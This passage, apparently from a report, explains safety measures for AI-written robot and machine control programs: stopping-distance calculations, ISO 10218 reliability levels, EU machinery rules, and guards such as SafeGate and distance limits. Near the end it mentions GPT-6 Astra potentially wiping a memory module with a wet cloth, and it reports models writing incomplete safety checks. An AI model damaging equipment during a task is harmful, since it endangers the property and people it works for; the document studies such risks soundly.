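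These measures protect people from all three failures because they work regardless of why the program is wrong, but they depend on assumptions about the machine. Suppose a light beam stops a robot when somebody walks through it at 1.6 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then slows by 5 m/s every second. From 1 m/s, the arm stops in 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 seconds, during which the person walks 0.48 m. From 2 m/s, it takes 0.5 seconds and the person walks 0.8 m. If the engineer placed the beam 0.6 m from the arm's reach and the generated program doubles the speed from 1 m/s to 2 m/s, the beam is too close. The safety controller therefore has to limit the speed as well.

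Independent protection does much less to prevent damage to the workpiece. A lathe can ruin a part with its door closed, and a robot can drop a casting inside its fence, without exceeding any safety limit.

### What the standards require

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 has two parts, one for the robot and one for the complete application, including the surrounding cell. According to The Robot Report, the first part now has clearer requirements for functional safety, which is protection that depends on a control system working correctly. It also has new requirements for robots that share space with people. The automation supplier IDEC adds that robots now fall into two classes based on their mass, force and speed, with safety requirements that match the risk.

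IBF Solutions gives the default reliability for several safety functions in the second part:

| Safety function | What it must do | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stop all hazardous functions | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Stop the hazardous functions that the protective devices control | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function, required in some cases | Trigger a protective stop | PL d or SIL 2 |
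| Reduced speed | Keep the speed at or below the set limit, at most 250 mm/s | PL d or SIL 2 |

ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related parts of machine controls, defines performance levels (PL) from a to e. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, defines safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. PL d and SIL 2 both correspond to a rate of between one dangerous failure of a safety function in ten million hours and one in a million. Even at the higher rate, a machine that runs 4,000 hours a year would have one dangerous failure of that function in 250 years.

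These rates cover random hardware failures. A programming mistake is present from the start, so both standards also require a controlled development process for safety software, with a written specification, reviews and tests. Asking a model for a safety function and trying it a few times would fall far short of this requirement.

ISO 10218 does not cover medical robots, household products or service robots in places open to the public, according to ISO's *Robotics* (2025).

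### What EU law requires

The EU's machinery regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. An amendment in July 2026 left that date unchanged, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirmed it in August. EUROGIP is a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe.

The regulation's most relevant requirement for AI-written programs is that "errors in the control system logic shall not lead to hazardous situations". This applies whether a person or a model wrote the logic. The regulation also requires that a machine not start unexpectedly or drop what it is holding, including after a power cut. Machines designed to act with some autonomy must stay within their defined task and movement space.

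Machines must keep evidence of changes to their software, and for safety software they must keep a log of uploaded versions covering five years. The log could help investigators identify which version was running during an accident, but these rules don't require a record of whether a model wrote it. A factory that has a model rewrite a machine's program may also be making a "substantial modification" under the regulation, which includes unplanned digital changes that create a new hazard and require additional protection.

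The regulation has special assessment procedures for safety functions that use machine learning and change their own behaviour. A PLC program that a model wrote, and that stays the same afterwards, does not seem to belong in that category. The July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also narrows what counts as a safety component under the EU's AI Act, excluding AI intended only for automation.

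The amendment moves the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in machinery into the machinery regulation, through further rules that must apply by 2 August 2028. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, argue that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and never applies the emergency brake. EUROGIP had already pointed out that the existing health and safety requirements still apply in full until then, although the effect of the change will depend on how the Commission writes the new rules. The delay matters most where AI is itself the safeguard, as in the forklift, and less for an ordinary control program, because the rule on logic errors applies from January either way.

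The regulation excludes research machines for temporary use in laboratories, which may cover many of the robots in the experiments described earlier.

### Hazards that nobody listed

A guard covers only the hazards that someone thought of. If the model that wrote the program also drafts the list of hazards, it may leave out the ones it overlooked in the program. This is the main objection to relying on guards, and tests that share a program's mistakes have the same weakness.

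In one of the comparison methods in the VeBot experiment, the model wrote its own checks into its Python programs. On the real robot, this method solved at most two more of the 15 tasks than one that relied on error messages alone, and with two of the five models it made no difference. Nie and colleagues found that the models' checks were often incomplete and missing from critical instructions.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes SafeGate, a system that compares each task with a library of known hazards. When it finds a dangerous task that is not in the library, it prompts the user to add an entry. The library can therefore grow, but only if SafeGate detects that the unlisted task is dangerous.

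A better starting point is a list of hazards that people wrote for machines in general, such as the requirements in the EU machinery regulation. These cover unexpected starts, power cuts, falling objects, extreme heat and people shut inside a machine, among other hazards. The manufacturer must also identify the hazards of the particular machine, including those from foreseeable misuse. A model can suggest additions, but it should not decide when the list is complete.

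Some protection needs no such list, because simple physical limits work without any understanding of the task. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, give an example for a mobile robot with a laser distance sensor. The robot may move only if this holds in every direction within a set angle of its heading:

```
distance to nearest obstacle − length of move ≥ safety distance
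```

If the nearest obstacle is 1.2 m away and the safety distance is 0.3 m, the robot may move 0.8 m but not 1.0 m. This rule applies regardless of what the obstacle is or what the move is for. A speed limit is even simpler. The kinetic energy of a moving arm is half its mass times the square of its speed, so at 0.25 m/s it has a sixteenth of the energy it would have at 1 m/s, whatever the program is meant to do.

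This reply is strong where the danger is a moving machine hitting a person, but even simple limits contain assumptions. Zhang and colleagues treat turning on the spot as safe, which is reasonable for a compact robot but not for one carrying a long pipe. A slow arm can still crush a hand against a wall unless its force is limited too. A machine tool limited to a harmless force couldn't cut steel, so people have to stay behind a guard.

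Physical limits also don't prevent hazards that come from the task itself. GPT-6 Astra could have wiped the computer memory module with a wet cloth at any speed, and pouring acid into bleach takes very little force. Someone who knows the materials has to write the rule that prevents this kind of harm.
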